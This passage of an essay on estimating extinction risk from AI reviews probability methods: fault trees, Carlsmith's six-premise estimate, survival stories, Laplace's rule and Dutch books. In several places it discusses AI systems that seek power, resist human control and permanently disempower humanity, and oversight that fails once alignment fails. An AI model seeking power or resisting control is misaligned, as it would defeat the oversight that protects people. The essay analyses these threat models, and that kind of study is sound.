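In the classic demonstration, *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many failures out of a hundred each reason would account for. The full diagram had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw it attributed an average of 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

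A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had given those three branches 39%, so if the second group had noticed what was missing, it would have given "all other problems" about 47%. It gave 14%. A third group saw a diagram without the battery, the fuel system and other engine trouble. It should have given "all other problems" about 61%, but it gave about 23%. Both groups moved most of the missing probability to the branches that remained. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what the diagram left out. People also gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

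One explanation is that people forget causes that aren't listed, but Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that this can't be the full explanation. In the five studies of *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they asked people to assign probabilities to a complete set of possibilities, which they divided differently for different groups. People's answers leaned towards an even split over the cases listed. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes drawing up such lists. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start from an even split and then adjust too little.

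Suppose a forecaster would put extinction by AI at 5% if nothing distorted her judgement, but she starts by splitting the probability evenly among the options on a survey and moves only halfway from there to 5%. (Halfway is just an illustration.) If the options are "extinction" and "no extinction", she starts at 50% and answers 27.5%. If they are extinction and nine kinds of survival, she starts at 10% and answers 7.5%. Anyone who quotes a p(doom) from a survey should therefore check what the other options were. Knowledge of a subject reduces this effect somewhat, but even experts have little evidence about human extinction.

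### Chains of steps

People who want to improve on a guess often break a scenario into steps. The probability that all the steps happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has a 60% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But someone could equally break survival into steps. If survival needs five safeguards and each has an 80% chance of working given that the earlier ones worked, the probability of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance of catastrophe. Neither 60% nor 80% sounds extreme, so a reader might accept either list.

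The best-known staged estimate for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems that make and carry out plans seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split this scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

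| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand the value of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% |
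| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith described the result as highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the credences can produce a change of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each (and stopping at 100% for the last) gives a product of about 13%, while subtracting ten points from each gives about 1.6%. Two people who differ slightly on every premise could therefore disagree about the conclusion by a factor of eight.

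Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, objects to this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination the following summer. This isn't conclusive, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky thinks the method was at fault, and he gives three reasons.

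People tend to forget that the probability of surviving each stage should assume the candidate has survived the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is hard to get rid of, so he deserves much more than 50% at the sixth. If we have no idea how good a candidate is at surviving, and treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, his chance at the first stage is 1/2. If he survives, it is 2/3 at the second stage, then 3/4, and so on up to 6/7 at the sixth. His chance of surviving all six is therefore 1/7, or about 14%, which is about nine times what it would be if each stage were 50%.

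People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. If someone never goes above 90%, ten practically certain steps will have a combined probability of about 35%, so anybody can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Finally, some of the steps may not be necessary, because the same outcome could happen in another way.

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if the inputs are right and every step is necessary. Carlsmith took care with the inputs by making each premise explicitly assume the earlier ones, and he added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps. He also said that AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. His 5% was therefore not an estimate of the total danger from AI, though people who quote it don't always mention this.

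In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, praised the report as clear and well reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. One of his concerns was that Carlsmith described disaster as needing many things to go wrong, as in the example of the five steps, when it may be more natural to think that a good outcome needs many things to go right, as in the example of the five safeguards.

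It is just as easy to overestimate the risk by listing many routes to disaster. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 65%. People who hesitate to go above 90% for a step may also hesitate to go below 10% for a route, and then each new route they think of raises their estimate of the total risk. A long list of dangers therefore needs as much scrutiny as a long list of obstacles.

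### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn Carlsmith's method round. As Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes, most of the debate takes humanity's survival for granted and asks what might end it. The three philosophers start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it. They find four main possibilities:

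- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Any one of these four stories is enough for humanity to survive, unlike the five safeguards in the earlier example. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They imagine several characters who give each story the following chances of success if the earlier ones have failed.

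| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though they differ only by a factor of nine on each survival story. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%. They put her range for destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. (Five stories would give 24%.)

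They conclude that the danger is significant, say at least 5%, and that ruling it out would take unreasonable confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed more than 75% of the time. That seems a fair challenge to an optimist, but many optimists would accept that estimate, and the arithmetic doesn't show that they are wrong.

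The case against such optimism depends on the difficulties the paper finds in each story. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, and it can help improve itself. A ban would need almost every country to give up a race it would like to win. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources and resist our plans to control them. Oversight has to keep working as the systems become more capable, and a long series of brief dangerous periods could add up to a high risk even if the risk in each is small.

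This last difficulty is serious partly because the paper's time horizon is a few thousand years. Besides extinction, its definition of destruction includes a population collapse that lasts for millennia and a future in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. None of the figures in the table is therefore a probability of extinction alone, which would have to be lower.

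The four stories may not be the right partition. Commenting on an early version of the paper, Grossi (2025) argued in *What are the odds?* that even someone who is indifferent about every layer should put the chance of destruction above 6.25%. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, but this fails if alignment has failed. Grossi divides oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. This cuts the chance that oversight works after alignment fails from 50% to 25%, and raises the chance of destruction to 9.4%. If he also separates out oversight that works by banning AI research, the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

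Grossi's general point is good, and Cappelen and colleagues say that some of the difficulties facing alignment also affect oversight. But his figures don't follow from his assumptions. He assumes that successful alignment always brings AI-based oversight with it, so if AI has become powerful and alignment has a 50% chance, AI-based oversight must have at least a 50% chance. He also assumes that AI-based oversight makes up exactly half of the total chance of oversight. The total would then have to be 100%, and destruction would be impossible. A safer approach is to keep the product rule and estimate directly how well oversight would work if alignment had already failed.

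Bans need the same care. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads governments to cut off funding for AI research, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. Researchers would then understand it less well than if the work had gone on openly, so the attempted ban would have weakened oversight. The formula can allow for this only if its user remembers that the third and fourth coins are tossed in a world where people may have tried a ban and failed.

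Grossi also tries adding a fifth story for all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. At 50%, it halves the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it is really four stories at 50% each, the chance falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can sensibly give the extra story a number or even a range, and probably can't give one for destruction either. The starship example has the same problem. The chance falls to 0.39% because someone has added four more stories and assigned 50% to each, and it would be a mistake to find that reassuring.

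The philosopher Leonard Dung offers a more useful way to deal with missing scenarios in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. A list of ways to survive will probably leave some out, so an estimate based on it tends to overstate the danger and gives an upper limit. A list of ways to be destroyed, like Carlsmith's, will also leave some out, so it gives a lower limit. Dung recommends using both. He thinks adding a category for "everything else" doesn't help, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't considered. His example of a neglected scenario is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them beyond human control, which keep one another from taking over.

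Using both methods also provides a check, because if the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This happens to someone who accepts Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% and gives each of the four survival stories 50%. Part of the conflict may come from definitions, since Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity, whereas Cappelen and colleagues leave out futures in which AI holds political power but people still run their own lives. If the definitions don't explain the conflict, she has to change one of her estimates.

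In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their method gives an upper limit, and they are happy to add Dung's world of rival AI systems as a fifth story. If it had a 10% chance of saving us after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 5.6%. They doubt that they have overestimated the danger by much. They compare themselves to a host who wonders whether a friend will come to a party and lists the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. There could be some other reason, but it would be rather strange if the real one weren't on the list.

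Even the upper limit is not completely certain. They grant, in reply to Vredenburgh, that a race to build AI could lead to a nuclear war between the United States and China before anyone builds a powerful system. Their model would count this as a technical or cultural plateau, and so as survival.

The party comparison also assumes that people are good at noticing when a list is incomplete. The car experiment suggests that they aren't, since even mechanics with long experience of cars that wouldn't start were insensitive to the gaps. A host can draw on experience of many parties, but nobody has experienced the situation that the four survival stories describe.

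## Does the historical record make extinction unlikely by default?

Nobody has lived alongside machines more capable than people, but humanity has a long record of surviving other dangers. Over roughly 300,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has survived ice ages, huge volcanic eruptions, plagues and its own wars. No invention has wiped us out, and everyone who predicted that the world would end by now was wrong. A sceptic can therefore argue that we should give extinction a very low probability until someone produces strong evidence of a particular danger. This argument, the first of Alexander's three readings of Cowen, is better than the argument from many scenarios because it is based on actual events instead of imagined futures.

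The sceptic can add that ignorance is no reason for a high estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have an enormous eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

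Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) has noticed that some people who worry about AI seem to start from a credence near 50% and ask for evidence that would lower it. Others, including him, start from a low credence and want arguments for raising it. The evidence about AI is too weak to bring the two groups to agreement, so a lot depends on whether the historical record supports one starting point over the other.

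### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula that people still use for events with few precedents or none. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if one starts by treating every value of the underlying chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) sets out the reasoning, which also gave the 11/12 for a coin of unknown bias after ten heads. In effect, the formula adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, which keeps the estimate above zero for events that have never happened.

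To use the formula for extinction, someone has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case is compared. Three possible choices are:

| Reference class | Trials | How often the bad outcome happened | Estimate for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries in which *Homo sapiens* might have died out | 3,000 | 0 | 1/3,002, or 0.03% |
| Major inventions that might have killed everyone | 100 | 0 | 1/102, or 1% |
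| Human-like species that met a more intelligent successor | 12 | 12 | 13/14, or 93% |

Alexander suggested the inventions and the successor species on Astral Codex Ten, without recommending either, to show that for every reassuring base rate someone else can find an alarming one. Users of the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis". The highest estimate in the table is almost 2,800 times the lowest, and all the estimates use the same formula, so the result depends mostly on the choice of class.

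The trials are also of different kinds, and the 1% for inventions applies to each new invention. If people make ten more major inventions this century, then under the rule the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 101/111, or 9%.

Laplace's rule tends to overestimate the probability of unprecedented events. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, it assigns a 50% chance to the event in the first trial. Applied to the first humans, with each century as a trial, it would have given them a 50% chance of dying out within a century and only a 1 in 3,001 chance of lasting 3,000 centuries.

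*A toy model for technological existential risk* treats inventions as balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball stands for a catastrophic technology. One commenter objected that Laplace's rule always predicts a black ball eventually, even though the urn may contain none. Suppose someone is initially 50% sure that no invention could ever kill everyone, and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. After 100 harmless inventions, her estimate of the chance that the next one is a black ball is (1/102) × (1/102), or about 0.01%, which is about a hundredth of what Laplace's rule alone gives.

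Laplace knew that his rule was only for people who know nothing else. He calculated that someone who had seen the sun rise every day for 5,000 years could bet about 1.8 million to 1 on its rising tomorrow, but added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood why it rises. The philosopher of science John Norton goes further, arguing that we may use a precise probability only if facts about the case justify that precision, and that otherwise the number may be just a product of the method.

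### Which reference classes can be defended?

A reference class is useful if the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents because tomorrow's drivers are much like yesterday's. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it.

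They accept that this is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to several wider classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. So a forecaster doesn't have to give up just because an event is the first of its kind.

The 3,000 centuries are a good reference class for dangers that have stayed about the same throughout, such as asteroids. But nuclear weapons have existed for less than one of those centuries, so we can't use the other 2,999 to estimate the risk from them.

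Most of the 100 inventions, such as the plough and the printing press, could never have killed everyone. We could instead count only those that might have, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If there have been three of these and none has caused extinction so far, Laplace's rule gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance that the next one will. This class is more relevant, but it contains so few cases that the answer comes mostly from the two imaginary trials the rule adds.

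Earlier human species resemble humans facing AI in one important way, since they competed with something more intelligent. But the claim that each successor wiped out its predecessor goes well beyond the fossil evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say only that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction (*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, 2019). *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Every human species except ours has died out, so any list of our predecessors will show a 100% extinction rate, whatever killed them. Those species also did not design or train their successors, as humans do with AI.

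New technologies do sometimes have a good reference class. Some physicists worried that a particle collider might create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) explain in *Extinction of the human species* that cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies than any collider reaches, without causing a catastrophe. These collisions are a defensible reference class because the physical process is so similar, but we have no class that close for AI.

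### The natural extinction rate

The best use of humanity's survival record is to put a limit on the danger from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall asked how high the total yearly chance of extinction from these causes could be, given how long humans have lasted. This approach covers hazards that nobody has discovered, since our ancestors survived those too, while adding up the probabilities of a list of hazards might leave some out.

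Their model assumes a constant yearly chance of extinction, μ. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then

P(survival) = e^(−μ*t*)

If μ were 1 in 10,000 a year, humans would have had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in a million, they would have had an 82% chance. The researchers compared each possible rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, which makes survival almost certain. They rejected a rate with modest confidence if it made survival less than a tenth as likely as the baseline did, and with near certainty if less than a millionth as likely.

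| Where the record starts | Length in years | Yearly limit, modest confidence | Yearly limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

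A yearly chance of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.11% per century, and 1 in 870,000 is about 0.01%. These are upper limits, so the real rate could be much lower.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. The highest mammal extinction rate they considered is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Human-like species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit if each one killed everybody. But the largest eruption of the last two million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

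So the sceptic is right about natural extinction, and for a good reason. But the result, as the paper clearly says, covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. We can still use it to assess claims about natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year must also believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made disease between 14 and 870 times more dangerous, depending on which limit they accept. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems people now depend on.

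A long survival record can be badly misleading when a new danger arrives, as the extinction of other animals shows. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, at the background rate of the last two million years we would expect 9 extinctions among 29,400 vertebrate species between 1900 and 2050. About 543 vertebrate species have already disappeared since 1900. If those now on the brink also disappear, the total will be 1,058, or 117 times the expected number. Most of these species had survived for a very long time before humans threatened them.

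### Can survivors trust a record of survival?

Nobody could ever discover that humanity had died out in the past, and some researchers think this makes history look safer than it was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from being here to count them. A toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had led to the same conclusion.

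Suppose 200 planets each have an even chance of a supereruption in a given period, and an eruption leaves survivors one time in ten. About 100 planets have no eruption, and about 10 of the other 100 have survivors. People therefore remain on about 110 planets, only 10 of which have had an eruption. They see a rate of about 1 in 11, but the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for this. They supposed that humans could study their own past only after some further development, such as language or science, which might take a very long time. If that development depended on a single lucky step, the correction raised their limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that got as far as science would mostly have done so early. They would therefore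 have a short history, and one of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

The correction is large only if science had to take almost exactly as long as it did. In that case, by their method, we can learn almost nothing from our long record. They find it implausible that science had to take that long, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

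In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. He accepts the arithmetic about the planets but says it leaves out some of the evidence. The survivors know how many eruptions there were and also that they have survived for many periods, which would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common.

Suppose the survivors find one eruption in eleven periods. If the true chance is 1/2 per period, the probability of this history is 11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1, or about 0.05%. If the true chance is 1/11, the probability is (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. The history is 72 times more likely with the lower chance. The 0.1 is the chance of surviving the one eruption, and it cancels out of the comparison because it appears in both calculations. The survivors should reason as they would about a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses.

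Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on our volcanoes, so she can take the record at face value. If someone on Earth knows the same facts, it is hard to see why he should reach a different conclusion.

I find nothing wrong with the coin calculation but, as Thomas acknowledges, the argument about the Martian depends on a disputed principle about how to treat evidence of which person you are.

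For natural extinction, little depends on who is right, since even the single-step correction less than doubles the limit.

### Asteroids and nuclear war

Astronomers have what they need to make a good estimate of the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and frequency falls with size in a regular way, so they can work out how often larger impacts happen. They also know from physics roughly how much energy an impact releases and how large an asteroid must be to cause a global disaster. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Those at least 5 km across hit about once every 6 million years, or a 1 in 60,000 chance per century.

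The frequency of impacts gives a useful upper limit on the probability of extinction by asteroid, since an asteroid can't kill everyone unless it hits the Earth. The probability itself could be lower. Some researchers think people would survive even an impact like the one 66 million years ago that probably killed the dinosaurs, and titotal adds that nobody has good data on whether humanity could deflect a large asteroid.

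Historical data alone would not be enough to estimate the chance of extinction. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the death tolls closely followed a statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the curve would have to hold for attacks ten million times deadlier than any in the data. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger. For asteroids, physics gives some reason to trust this kind of extrapolation.

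Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 2.8%, the chance of going 80 years without one would be just over 10%. If it were 0.1%, that chance would be 92%. By the modest standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, the record can't rule out either rate. Yet over the next century, a yearly chance of 2.8% implies a 94% chance of nuclear war, while 0.1% implies only about 10%.

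Laplace's rule doesn't remove the difficulty. If each year is a trial, it gives a 50% chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in war in the next 80 years. If the whole 80 years is one trial, it gives 33%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, noticed this problem and suggested a formula that doesn't depend on the length of a trial. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing will happen in the next *t* years is

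1 / (1 + *t*/*T*)

With 80 years behind us and 80 ahead, the formula gives 50%. It makes the answers consistent, but Sevilla and Erdil warn that it is a poor guide when the record is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. For 3,000 centuries of human survival, counting in years instead of centuries makes almost no difference to the result.

Counting peaceful years also ignores how close some of them came to war. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. With Kennedy's lower figure, this puts the chance of extinction that year at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. Neither Kennedy's estimate nor the one-in-a-thousand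 assumption is based on observed frequencies, but anyone who thinks the risk that year was below the natural limit has to reject at least one of them.

Researchers also disagree about the effects of such a war. The main route to extinction is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team that estimates more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another that expects much less soot and milder effects. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors less able to cope with other threats. That judgement rests on models of smoke and harvests, which the 80 years of peace have not tested.

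### When "no evidence" is evidence

A lack of evidence for a danger, which sceptics often cite, is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for the danger and would have found it if it were real.

Astronomers have now tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than 1 km across. Suppose that before the search, the chance that one of them would hit the Earth this century was 1 in 5,000, and that the search had a 95% chance of finding it if it was there. The astronomers find nothing on course to hit us. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

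(0.0002 × 0.05) / (0.0002 × 0.05 + 0.9998 × 1) ≈ 0.00001

The chance falls to about 1 in 100,000, close to the published estimate of 1 in 120,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report. Having no evidence of an approaching asteroid is very reassuring here because telescopes would probably have detected one. Without telescopes, people would also have had no evidence, but the 0.05 in the formula would have been 1 and the chance would have stayed at 1 in 5,000.

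Mirror bacteria are closer to the case without telescopes. These are hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, arguing that they would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. No mirror bacterium has ever harmed anyone, but that isn't evidence against the biologists' argument, because nobody has made one.

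Much the same is true of deaths caused by AI. titotal notes that they are far fewer than deaths from terrorism, and that extrapolating from them would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction. But that estimate would apply to today's systems, and people worry mainly about more capable ones. Tests of current systems are better evidence if the dangerous behaviour would probably show up in those systems. If it would appear only in later ones, passing the tests should reduce the worry very little.

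The burden of proof therefore can't settle what to believe. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case, but the acquittal doesn't mean he is probably innocent. Someone with no evidence about a danger is left with her starting credence, and she needs a reason for that number too. She can base it on the frequency of impacts for asteroids, but humanity's long survival gives her a much weaker basis for AI. She can still ask for detailed arguments before accepting a high figure.

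Garfinkel thinks that a person who first hears of a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of being as bad as it sounds. If she could then study it properly, he thinks there would be about a 90% chance that she would end up less worried. Climate researchers can often rule possibilities out because they have tested models and data on past temperatures. People who study the risks of advanced AI have mostly analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems that may differ greatly from later ones. The people most worried about AI may be worried partly because it is so hard to study. Garfinkel does not think this makes them irrational, since they can expect that a clearer view would probably reassure them and still not have one.

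## Why put a number on something that has never happened?

Garfinkel didn't count anything to get his 10%, and nothing that happens later will show that 10% was right and 5% was wrong. The same is true of Alexander's 33%. Bayesians, who think that credences should obey the laws of probability and change according to Bayes' rule, defend such numbers. They argue that beliefs that break these laws are inconsistent, that anyone making a choice relies on a rough probability whether or not she states it, and that other people understand a number better than a phrase like "pretty unlikely".

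### Betting prices and sure losses

If 30% of the balls in an urn are red, 70% of them must be some other colour. It is less obvious that someone who is 30% sure of drawing red must be 70% sure of not drawing it, because beliefs aren't counts of anything.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the usual argument that a person must put a number on such an event to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The argument relies on Ramsey's link between beliefs and bets. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if it rains in London tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If a woman would be equally happy to buy or sell it for 40p, her credence in rain is 40%.

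Suppose she is also only 40% sure that it will stay dry. She will then sell a ticket on rain for 40p and a ticket on no rain for another 40p. If someone buys both, she takes in 80p but must pay out £1, because exactly one ticket will win. She loses 20p whatever the weather. If she had been 60% sure of each, someone could have sold her both tickets for £1.20, and she would again have lost 20p. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to £1.

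People can easily make a less obvious mistake of this kind. Suppose the car that won't start has only one fault, and a man thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in the battery, a 20% chance that it is in the fuel system, and a 30% chance that it is in one or the other. He will buy the two separate tickets for 40p in all and sell the combined ticket for 30p. If the fault is in either place, he collects £1 and pays £1. If it is somewhere else, no ticket pays out. Either way he loses 10p. Anyone who gives a cause more weight when it is split in two, as people tended to do in the fault-tree experiment, could lose money like this.

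A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability is vulnerable to one, and two mathematicians proved in 1955 that obeying those laws prevents one.

The threat of losing money is a weak reason to be consistent, because a person can refuse to bet. The same prices could even bring her a sure gain if someone took the other side. Ramsey and de Finetti thought the real fault was a kind of inconsistency. Two tickets that together are certain to pay £1 are worth £1, but the woman values them at 80p. This argument also applies to extinction, even though nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Someone who is 40% sure that humanity will die out this century and 40% sure that it won't has made the same mistake.

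The argument assumes that each person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell. Many people would buy the rain ticket for 20p but sell it only for 60p, and philosophers who reject single numbers think this is reasonable.

### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem covers choices in general, not only bets at stated prices. It has seven conditions. One is the sure-thing principle, which most players of Ellsberg's urn game break. Another is that a person must be able to rank all her options without going in circles. Someone who meets all seven conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and *Savage subjective probability* explains that only one set of probabilities fits her choices.

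The probabilities come from comparing bets. Suppose a woman would rather win £100 if someone uses a nuclear weapon in war by 2050 than if a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. But she would rather bet on three heads in a row than on the nuclear weapon. Her credence that someone will use one in war by 2050 must then lie between 1/16 and 1/8, and comparisons involving more tosses would narrow that range.

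This method needs prizes that are worth the same to her in every state, and £100 is worth nothing to her if everybody is dead. She could also choose as if she had certain beliefs without having them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that someone could satisfy Savage's conditions while holding beliefs quite different from the probabilities he would derive, although those probabilities seem the best explanation of her choices.

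Even if we accept both arguments, they don't establish how likely extinction is. A person who gives extinction 20% and survival 80% is consistent, and so is one who gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't should move the first person from 20% to about 71% and the second from 0.1% to about 1%. With enough such evidence they would end up close together, but the debate about AI lacks evidence that strong. Philosophers call the choice of a starting point the problem of the priors, and even Bayesians disagree about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*.

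*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on how effective altruists reason, raises a doubt that is closer to radical uncertainty. The theorems describe ideal agents who already have a complete list of the ways the world could be. The essay imagines someone at a poker table who doesn't know the rules, what is in the deck, or even what a card game is. She could assign probabilities to her confused ideas about what is going on and choose the action with the highest expected value, but she would do better to ask what everyone is doing. Copying one thing that ideal agents do doesn't necessarily make people more like them.

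A Bayesian can correctly answer that "humanity goes extinct this century" and "it doesn't" cover every possibility, including those nobody has thought of. But "I will win this hand" and "I won't" also cover every possibility in a card game, and the credence in winning of a player who is confused about the game isn't worth much. She should try to learn the game before relying on a number, though she may have to play her hand first.

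### Does every choice involve a probability?

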